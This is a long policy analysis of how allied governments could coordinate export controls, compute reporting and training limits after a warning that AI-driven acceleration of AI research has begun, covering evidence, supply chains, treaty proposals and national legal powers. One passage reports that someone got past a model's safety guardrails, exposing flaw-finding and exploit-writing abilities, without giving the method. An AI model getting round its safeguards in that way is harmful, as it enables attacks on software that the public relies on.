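# Coordinating allied export controls and compute measures after a warning of AI acceleration

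## What an AI acceleration warning is and what export controls can reach

An AI acceleration warning is a notice from one government to others that AI acceleration has begun or is close. AI acceleration means a marked rise in the pace of AI progress because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Many researchers call this recursive self-improvement, since the systems help build their own successors. A government that believes acceleration has begun or is close could ask its allies for joint controls on what AI research depends on, chiefly advanced chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power and access to the most capable models.

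Responding to a warning would require allies because no state holds the whole AI supply chain. An American company designs the best-known AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, Korean companies supply much of their memory, and the factories cannot work without Dutch and Japanese machines. Most of these states already have a suitable legal tool in export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. Lawmakers wrote these rules for weapons and militarily useful machinery, and they fit some parts of the AI supply chain far better than others.

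### The evidence behind a warning

A government drafting a warning in December 2026 would probably start with time horizons. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a large set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a stricter version, for 80% success. In March 2025 the horizon for frontier models was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and reports that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, time horizons would grow roughly tenfold in a year.

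The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a perfectly measured horizon would not be enough to justify a warning, because steady exponential growth can come from more chips, money and staff. To show acceleration, a government needs evidence that progress has become faster than before and that AI is the cause.

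Some of that evidence comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the research tasks that the company's staff hand to AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure improved ability alone.

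These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. A success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's everyday research work, far short of 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success and found that those extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A sceptical ally could cite this comparison.

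The most direct evidence of acceleration concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR spent months studying the company's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase (as reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI's share was around 80%, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that figure to derive a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI alone. By Anthropic's own measure, AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating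 AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance.

Current models, however, are still weak at work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. Choosing a research direction can't be checked this way, and if it stays hard for AI, the speed-up could level off.

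A warning issued now could credibly state that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI development at one leading company, but not that the pace will keep rising. Allies would struggle to check even the claim of doubling, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the ground that it could help other developers speed up. A government that asked the Netherlands or Japan to give up export sales because of that evidence would need a way to share it in confidence. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish regular indicators of recursive self-improvement, which would at least give foreign officials a common set of data.

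### Whether a government has issued one

The closest thing to an acceleration warning was a speech by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, on 30 November 2026. He said that AI could improve faster than people can keep it under control, and cited a finding by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can*, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the speech as a call for urgent international agreement. The speech had the main element of a warning, a head of government relying on his own state's technical assessment. But it was not a notice to other governments listing the controls requested, and no joint control has followed it.

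Earlier statements are further from being an acceleration warning. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of an AI threat while urging companies to adopt AI (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). In September a group of heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In response, Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for immediate limits on AI companies' use of recursive self-improvement (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). Anthropic had asked AI developers in June to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

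No group of allies has yet adopted export controls in response to a warning of this kind. Any account of how they would do so, and how fast, therefore has to draw on similar cases: the 2022 controls on Russia, the talks between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking machines, the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, and the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress.

### The supply chain from design to model

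Six stages lie between an engineer's drawing and a user's question to an AI model.

| Stage | What happens | Where the leading firms or sites are |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software | United States |
| Chipmaking equipment | Firms build the machines that deposit, print, etch and inspect each layer of a chip | United States, Netherlands, Japan; Germany for optics and lasers |
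| Fabrication | Factories make processors and memory and package them together | Taiwan for processors, South Korea for memory |
| Data centre | Operators install chips by the thousand and connect them | United States and China |
| Cloud rental | Customers use the chips over a network | Mostly US companies, with sites in many countries |
| Model access | Users send requests to a trained model | United States and China |

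Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, shows how the first three stages fit together. Nvidia designed it in California. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor, which has 80 billion transistors, and mounts it beside stacks of fast memory from South Korea. Nvidia's newer, more powerful chips follow much the same route.

Such factories need lithography scanners, which use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The NXT:1980Di, made by the Dutch company ASML, is an immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanner. It sends light through a film of water, which lets it print features down to about 38 nanometres in one exposure. Factories make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. ASML also makes newer, more precise immersion models, and it is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are more advanced than any immersion scanner.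 The 1980Di's lenses come from Zeiss in Germany, and its light source comes from an ASML subsidiary in San Diego.

A state's position in the chip supply chain matters more when its products are hard to replace. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the joint Dutch and Japanese share of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers above 99% in 2019. It placed China's best lithography company more than fifteen years behind. American firms held exclusive or dominant positions in several other kinds of machine, including deposition and etching tools, while Japan also led in ultra-pure chemicals and in the tools that coat and develop wafers. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines alone, but that with Dutch or Japanese help its chipmaking could be running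 again in a year or two. That difference is still the best short argument for seeking allied cooperation, although the estimate comes from analysts who favoured allied action, and Chinese toolmakers have had almost four more years since then.

The later stages are concentrated in even fewer hands. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced models. They call these two countries the producer states and count all others as dependent to some degree. So although the Netherlands has a great deal of influence in negotiations over chipmaking machines, it has very little in negotiations over models.

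### How an export control works

Every export control starts with a list of controlled goods. The American list, the Commerce Control List, describes goods by technical parameters, so renaming a product does not exempt it. In the October 2023 version, an AI chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the main threshold is 4,800. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its score is roughly 15,800 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the threshold.

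Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to the destinations named in the rules, and the effect of the control depends on how officials treat applications. Officials may decide case by case. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant can show a strong reason, and under a policy of denial they always refuse. The US rules of 7 October 2022 on chipmaking equipment used two of these standards. According to CSIS, exporters needed a licence to supply eleven types of advanced machine to any customer in China. Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, in practice a ban, while factories in China owned by companies headquartered in a trusted country could expect case-by-case review.

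Lists of controlled equipment are a weak tool when the same machines also make ordinary chips. End-use rules address this by basing the licence requirement on what the buyer does. The October 2022 rules set the threshold for processors at the 16-nanometre generation, with separate limits for the two main kinds of memory. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had some factories producing at 14 nanometres and many others at 28 and above. A general-purpose American etching machine could go to a 28-nanometre site without a licence, but sending it to a 14-nanometre site required one, and applications faced a presumption of denial. End-user rules apply to named organisations instead. Organisations on Washington's Entity List need a licence for goods others may buy freely, and in December 2022 Washington added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the Chinese lithography company.

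End-use rules require much more work from exporters and their governments than rules based on a chip's score, which anyone can look up. To apply an end-use rule, exporters or governments must find out what a factory is making and keep checking after the machine arrives.

Export controls are fairly simple when goods leave from the country that controls them, but the H100 ships from Taiwan and the 1980Di from the Netherlands. US law covers such goods in two ways.

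The first is de minimis content, meaning the American parts in a foreign product. The whole product falls under US rules if the parts that would need a US licence for the destination exceed a set share of its value, usually 25% but 10% for a few embargoed states. A Dutch machine that sells for 100 could go to China without a US licence if it contained such parts worth 20, but not if they were worth 30. In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut the threshold to zero for a class of immersion scanners that includes the 1980Di, where the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. It exempted machines exported from a country that has them on its own control list. The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to the 1980Di in September 2024, and the Dutch government took over the decision on exports.

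The second route is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, whatever the value of their American parts. Whether it applies depends on how the product was made and where, or to whom, it is going. TSMC's factories use American machines and the H100 was designed with American technology, so shipping one from Taiwan to a Chinese data centre can require a US licence even if the chip has never been in the United States. The rule works best with local help, since American officials cannot inspect cargo in Taiwan. CSIS noted that Taiwan had publicly promised to support its enforcement.

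Dutch and Japanese controls mainly cover exports from their own territory. After a warning, the United States could extend its rules over much of the supply chain at once and ask its allies afterwards. The British and Dutch governments could not back a warning with the threat of such a move.

### From goods to services

Export controls are most effective on chipmaking machines. A lithography scanner fills a room, few companies build one, and it needs spare parts and visiting engineers for as long as it runs. The October 2022 rules covered components, expertise and advice as well as whole machines, so controls like these can gradually degrade equipment a buyer already owns by cutting off parts and service.

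Chips are harder to control because they are small and numerous, and an installed H100 will work for years without anything further from Nvidia or TSMC. A new licence rule would stop future shipments but leave installed chips running. Customers abroad can also rent an H100 by the hour without any goods crossing a border. Lawyers call this remote access, and a rule about the shipment of goods does not obviously apply to it.

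Model access is the furthest from what export law was built for, but the United States has already tried to control it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order had an effect within days, far sooner than any control on machines could. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without notice, including governments whose cooperation would be needed after a warning.

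None of these rules restricts research that a company does in its own country with its own staff and chips. METR measured its twofold speed-up at a company in San Francisco. Export controls could keep the resulting models, or the means to copy the achievement, from other countries, but they would not slow the company's own work.

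## Deciding what the joint measures are for

Export controls do not restrict a country's own laboratories, so they suit some responses to an acceleration warning better than others. A government that asks its allies to act may want to do at least four things, which are to deny compute to rival states, to slow AI development everywhere including at home, to find out where large amounts of compute are, or to gain something it can trade in talks on a wider agreement. Allies who share one of these aims may reject another.

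| Purpose | Fitting measure | Who bears most of the cost | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny compute to rivals | Licence rules for chipmaking machines, chips, rented compute and models | Dutch, Japanese and American toolmakers; Nvidia and its suppliers; cloud and AI companies | Machines: years. Chips: months. Access: days |
| Slow development everywhere | Limits on training runs and on some AI research | American AI and cloud companies | At once in domestic law; months before others can check it |
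| Know where compute is | Compulsory reports on chip sales and data centres | Chip sellers and data centre operators | Days or weeks for the largest sites; up to two years for small ones |
| Gain bargaining power | Controls with stated conditions for lifting them | The same exporters as under denial | When talks begin |

### Where the purposes conflict

Existing controls mostly serve denial, and how fast they work depends on what a government withholds. Cutting off rented compute or access to a model works within days, as the order on Anthropic's models did. A ban on chip exports leaves installed chips running, so a gap in computing power opens only over months. Controls on chipmaking machines take years, because withholding a machine has no effect until it would have started producing chips. Their effects also last longest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement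 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that an AI chip has a useful life of a few years, while new chipmaking capacity can add to supply for many.

China, the obvious target, still depends on imported chips, though less than it did. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the country has computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with about 20 million from the leading chip designers worldwide. The Chinese figure includes chips that users in China rent abroad. Market figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* show that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards to China, 55% of the market, down from a claimed 95% before sanctions. AMD, another American company, had 4%, and Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million cards. A complete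 ban on American cards would therefore remove roughly three-fifths of new cards, although cards differ a good deal in power.

Chinese developers have also adapted. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that compute is scarce in China and that companies there have responded with their own innovations. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty and that Chinese developers turned to models that need less compute.

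A general slowdown would cost American companies the most. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government with the legal power could quickly limit training at home, but it would have trouble maintaining the limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires rivals to check on one another.

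Locating compute is far easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments make large providers report the locations of their AI data centres. Outsiders can already estimate a good deal. The research behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* uses company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures to estimate how chips are divided among their main owners. The biggest sites can use as much power as a small city and are visible on satellite images. But armed forces may refuse to declare their data centres, and small clusters are much harder to find.

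Better tracking would also help with denial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on the ability to verify end use, detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from renting equivalent compute, none of which the controls themselves provide.

Controls give a government bargaining power if it is prepared to lift them, which conflicts with using them to deny a rival chips permanently. A rival that expects permanent denial has a strong reason to build its own chip industry and little reason to negotiate. It will also turn to smugglers, whose chips leave no sales records for a tracking scheme to use. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China this way, a very wide range for anyone who needs an inventory. Denial and tracking also conflict over rented compute. Barnett would rather have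 small buyers rent compute than own chips, since the hardware then stays in a few large data centres. A government intent on denial would stop customers in a rival state from renting, and would lose sight of whatever they used instead.

The US order on Anthropic's models is an example of a measure that fit its purpose badly. Woodward and Rogoyski relay reports that officials acted after someone found a way past the models' safety guardrails, which exposed abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks on them. An American could have used the same method, yet the order restricted only foreigners, including citizens of allied states. A government that has not settled on a purpose would do better to start with compulsory reporting, which is cheap, quick and useful for any of the four purposes.

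### Three proposals for a compute agreement

Researchers have drafted several agreements that combine these purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the mildest, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that regulate their own AI developers and pass checks by a new international agency. Each member would also require its companies to notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the calculations used to train a model). Later, companies might also need a risk assessment and official approval.

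Belfield proposes building the agreement in four steps. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then hold each successive owner of a chip responsible for it and audit the records at random. Next, they would require chips to have built-in security features, and finally they would withhold chips from states outside the scheme. The active members would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Their main motive, besides fear of badly controlled AI, would be to avoid supplying a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules.

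The proposal comes closer to using the measures as bargaining power, since a state can regain access by accepting the rules, although Belfield expects China to stay outside at first. It assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs and that chips go out of date too fast for anyone to stockpile them. Belfield concedes that large gains in algorithms, or in training across scattered sites, would weaken the case. He also put Chinese self-sufficiency in chips years or even decades away, an estimate that looks less safe now that Chinese makers supply about two-fifths of their home market. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build, which is far too long for a government that has just issued a warning.

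Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a draft treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to build it safely. The United States and China would jointly lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of Belfield's threshold for notification, and cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

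Members would also have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. The 16-H100 threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s working at half their top eight-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring is too slow for a banned run. The deadline looks optimistic, because an appendix to the same draft projects that registering clusters that small will take until the second year.

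Limits on compute alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers.

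Under the treaty, Taiwan and South Korea would have to admit monitors to their chip factories, and Taiwan would follow the treaty without signing it. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but every sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of a council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so ASML could need Beijing's approval to supply a factory in South Korea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead.

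The draft also depends on governments acting before AI can do much AI research. In August 2025 its drafters judged that running existing models would not obviously advance AI much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. An acceleration warning would mean this had changed. Barnett, who also worked on the treaty, notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Inspectors would then have to watch what people do with existing models, even on small clusters, which is much harder than looking for large training runs.

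*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop any training run above an agreed size, with 10²⁵ FLOP as one possible ceiling. Chip-producing states would set production quotas for their manufacturers, register factories and license exports with a maximum for each buyer. Cloud companies would verify the identity and plans of customers who rent large amounts of compute. The chips would enforce limits too. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip can perform a fixed number of calculations, then stops or slows down until an authority renews its allowance.

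Much of that machinery does not exist yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that companies could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year through a software update, but skilled attackers might defeat it. Tamper-proof modules need several years of research. Limits on the connections between chips could be ready in under a year, yet researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models of similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. The proposal also assumes political will, international cooperation and public demand, assumptions stated in its conclusion. In the first months after a warning, allies could use the proposal's export licences, sales records and customer checks, but they would have no technical control they could trigger immediately. Production quotas would fall hardest on Taiwan and South Korea.

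### What an import ban achieves

A hypothetical example shows how much denial could do in the time a warning might allow. Suppose a rival holds 100 units of compute and adds 8 a month, importing 6 and making 2 at home. All its suppliers then stop exports on the same day, and nobody smuggles.

| Months after the ban | Compute without a ban | Compute with a ban | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 102 | 6% |
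| 6 | 148 | 112 | 24% |
| 12 | 196 | 124 | 37% |
| 24 | 292 | 148 | 49% |

The ban immediately cuts the rival's monthly supply by three-quarters, but its existing stock took years to build and changes slowly. After six months the rival still has 112 units, up from 100 at the start. If it rented 10 of the original 100 units abroad, cutting off that access would remove as much compute in a day as the import ban withholds in just over seven weeks.

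Domestic supply can reduce the ban's effect. If the ban prompts the rival to double its own output to 4 units a month from the start, it has 124 units after six months and the shortfall drops to 16%. The ban also has less effect if imports start as a smaller share of new supply. If that share were 59%, as it was for cards in the Chinese sales figures, the six-month shortfall would be 19%.

Better algorithms do not change the percentage, but they shorten the delay. If algorithms do not improve, a rival under the ban needs 24 months to reach the 148 units it would otherwise have had after six, a delay of 18 months. If algorithms instead improve threefold a year, with or without a ban, each unit does 1.73 times as much work after six months as at the start, and an unrestricted rival has the equivalent of 256 original units (148 × 1.73). Under the ban, the rival reaches that level after about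 eight and a half months, when it has 117 units that each do about 2.2 times as much work as at the start. The delay falls from 18 months to two and a half. Estimates of algorithmic progress run as high as sixtyfold a year, according to Barnett, and at that rate the delay would be little more than three weeks.

Scarcity might also push engineers to find efficiency gains they would otherwise have missed. In the example, an extra gain of 32% would cancel the six-month shortfall. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings commentary arguing that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress in this way.

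However, researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a rival with fewer chips may improve its algorithms more slowly. AI acceleration would strengthen this effect, because the AI systems that do the research run on the same chips. The example leaves this effect out, so it may understate what a ban achieves. Even so, the example gives allies little reason to expect a chip ban alone to delay a capable rival by years.

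### Whether the warning state must restrain itself

An ally could accept all these figures and still refuse to join. A ban on exports to China would not slow the American company where METR measured acceleration. If acceleration is dangerous wherever it happens, the Dutch and Japanese governments would be giving up sales while the danger at that company remained. If it is dangerous only in a rival's hands, they would be giving up sales to protect an American lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that such leads will probably not last long. An ally that believed this would want to know how a few extra months would be used.

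Some allies can justify the joint measures without relying on American restraint. Belfield attributes their present cooperation on chips to shared concern about China's capabilities and to the politics of their alliances with Washington. A government that fears Chinese military use of AI can support denying China chips whatever American AI companies do. But it could have done so before the warning, and acceleration gives it a reason to hurry only if it believes the American side will use its advantage well.

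Supporters usually reply that joint denial gives developers time for safety work. With a longer lead, developers can stop to test a worrying system or improve their security without a less careful rival overtaking them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a joint ban added the two and a half months from the example, the pause could last about eight and a half months. The extra time would be useful to a laboratory with a specific problem to fix.

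This reply works only if developers pause. Export controls create the lead, but they don't determine how companies use it, and American developers also compete with one another. A company that fears losing customers to a domestic competitor is no freer to slow down when China is short of chips. Without a rule that binds all the leading American developers, the extra months could go into faster development.

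Theft could also undo the benefit. A rival that copied a finished model would avoid the cost of training it and would need far fewer chips to run it than to train it. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a hostile state requires stronger security. Unless security has improved greatly since then, a government that asks allies to deny chips should first make its own companies protect their models.

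It is also unclear whether a delay of a few months would be enough. Some AI companies hope to use AI to speed up research on making advanced systems safe. Scher and colleagues consider that a gamble and think a halt might have to last decades. In their view, a few months' delay would help mainly by giving governments time to negotiate a longer one.

If the warning state justifies the controls by the danger of acceleration, it has to accept limits at home, because the case for gaining time fails without them. These limits can stop short of a complete halt, which its rivals could exploit. A reasonable minimum would be the rules Belfield describes, which require notice of large training runs, a risk assessment and official approval before they start. The rules would also need to cover large-scale use of AI for AI research, since acceleration can continue between training runs. Allies will want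 other things in return for lost sales, but they could make these domestic limits a condition of the controls, so that their licence refusals lapse if an American developer goes ahead without the agreed review.

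## How quickly each government can lawfully act

Each government can restrict exports only under its own law, so allies that agree on a purpose must still act separately. The United States can bring a new licence rule into force on the day of publication. The Dutch government has brought one into force a day after announcing it. The 2025 update of the European Union's common control list took more than five months.

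The quickest step is to begin refusing licence applications for goods already on a control list, which requires no new rule. Officials might not announce the change. In early 2023 CSIS pointed out that the Dutch government might never publish a switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Japan tightened its licensing openly in July 2019, when it ended bulk licences for several chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea and gave exporters three days' notice.

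Since 2022, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have added much advanced chipmaking equipment to their export control lists. After a warning, they could stop shipments of that equipment while their lawyers worked on restrictions for unlisted goods, named buyers, and services such as repairs and advice.

### The United States

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, is the main American instrument. It allows controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and controls that significantly further U.S. foreign policy. Its other purposes include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, protecting critical infrastructure and preserving American military superiority. The commerce secretary runs the system in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and can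 also suspend or revoke existing licences.

Most federal agencies have to publish a draft rule, take comments and then defend the final version if somebody sues under the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from nearly all of this. The president must tell one Senate committee and one House committee about a proposed change in advance and explain the reasons, but the section sets no minimum notice period, so the shortest possible delay is the time officials need to write the rule. A letter to a single company is even faster. The head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Congress that the June 2026 letter to Anthropic had needed no interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

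The Act still requires officials to consider the economic impact first, use controls only as far as necessary, and seek matching controls from other governments. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer has sued the department despite the exemption, arguing in part that the letter exceeded the department's statutory authority.

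The president can also use emergency powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. But the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) shows that the Act still expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" exports, and that the Court distinguished tariffs from that kind of power.

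The president's emergency powers require a foreign threat, and a speed-up at a company in San Francisco is not one. The president would have to base the emergency on what a rival state might do with the technology. That would support a ban on exports to the rival, but not limits on American developers. Emergency powers would add little for chips and machines, since the Commerce Department can already act on those within days.

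Staffing may be a bigger constraint than law. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has lost many experts, including people who negotiated earlier deals with allies, and has sharply cut its staff's contact with foreign governments. The department could still publish a rule quickly, but it would have fewer people able to write technical definitions that Dutch and Japanese officials could copy.

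### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement is too slow

No ally has a statute this broad. Kevin Wolf, who ran US export controls under President Obama, told a British parliamentary inquiry in 2022 that only American officials could quickly change controls outside the international regimes without waiting for new legislation. In his evidence, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he traced the problem to the 1990s, when governments built the present system to stop the spread of weapons, and partly to bring post-Soviet Russia into that effort.

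Most entries on allied control lists come from four international regimes. The important one for chips and chipmaking machines is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members, including Russia, add items only by consensus. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that they can usually add items only once a year and that a new entry can take up to three years even in favourable conditions. At the doubling time METR estimates, AI time horizons would double ten times in three years.

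The Wassenaar Arrangement is slow, and Russia can veto any entry on its control list. The European Commission has said that Russia has already blocked controls on emerging technologies. The arrangement's founding document also rules out measures directed at any state or group of states. Even when members agree on an entry, each decides alone whether to grant a licence, so one member can go on allowing sales of an item that every member has listed.

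Supplier states get around this with plurilateral controls. A few of them agree on a technical description of the goods, and each government then adds it to its national list under its own law, without a treaty or a vote in Wassenaar. Some officials call the approach "Wassenaar minus one". The group can act as soon as its members are ready, but nothing obliges them to use the same wording, start on the same day or refuse the same applications. The approach works only if every member's law allows controls on goods that the regimes have not listed.

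### The European Union

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers civilian goods that also have military uses. Its common control list applies in all member states. The European Commission can change the list by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member governments) objects.

For the 2025 update, the European Commission (2025) sent its documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June and consulted national experts a week later. It adopted the act on 8 September. After a two-month period for objections, it published the act on 14 November, and the new list applied from the following day. The process took 163 days, not counting the drafting. Parliament and the Council could shorten the objection period by saying early that they will not object.

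The 2025 update to the EU's dual-use control list also included items that the international regimes could not agree on unanimously but that EU member states supported, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* traces this route to a Commission white paper of January 2024, so going from suggestion to a list in force took almost 22 months. The next use should be quicker because the Commission now has a precedent.

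A common list guarantees only that exporters must apply for a licence. National authorities decide whether to grant it, and CSIS notes that a government could approve every application. The Commission does not process applications, investigate exporters or prosecute them.

Member states can move faster alone. Article 9 of the regulation lets each of them control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission publishes these national lists (European Commission, 2026), and did so for the first time in October 2023 (European Studies Unit, 2023). Other member states can use a list under Article 10 once it is published, but it does not apply there automatically. An exporter needs a licence only if its own authority has told it that the goods may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns, according to Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use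 Regulation to Enter into Force*. If the Dutch list a machine, an exporter in another member state can still ship it freely until officials there send such a notice.

The regulation's catch-all clauses cover goods that are not on any control list. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* lists the main grounds: use in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and use as parts for military goods exported without permission. Officials can apply a catch-all to a single shipment as soon as they have evidence about the buyer. The clauses are poorly suited to broad measures because someone has to make that case separately for each customer.

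The EU can also impose sanctions, which are a separate system. Sanctions can name a country or a company, which the EU cannot do under the dual-use regulation, and they bind all member states. The Council must adopt them unanimously, so they could follow within days of a warning if all 27 governments were convinced, but a single government could block them indefinitely.

### The Netherlands and Germany

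In early 2023, before the Dutch government had published its controls on chipmaking machines, CSIS tried to work out which legal power it would use. The government could not rely on the Wassenaar control list, which covered EUV machines but not immersion scanners. The list controlled scanners with a light source shorter than 193 nanometres, and immersion scanners use exactly 193. It also controlled scanners that could print features of 45 nanometres or less, but that figure had to be calculated as the wavelength times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture of the lens. The formula gives about 50 nanometres for an immersion scanner (193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35), although the machine prints finer lines in practice.

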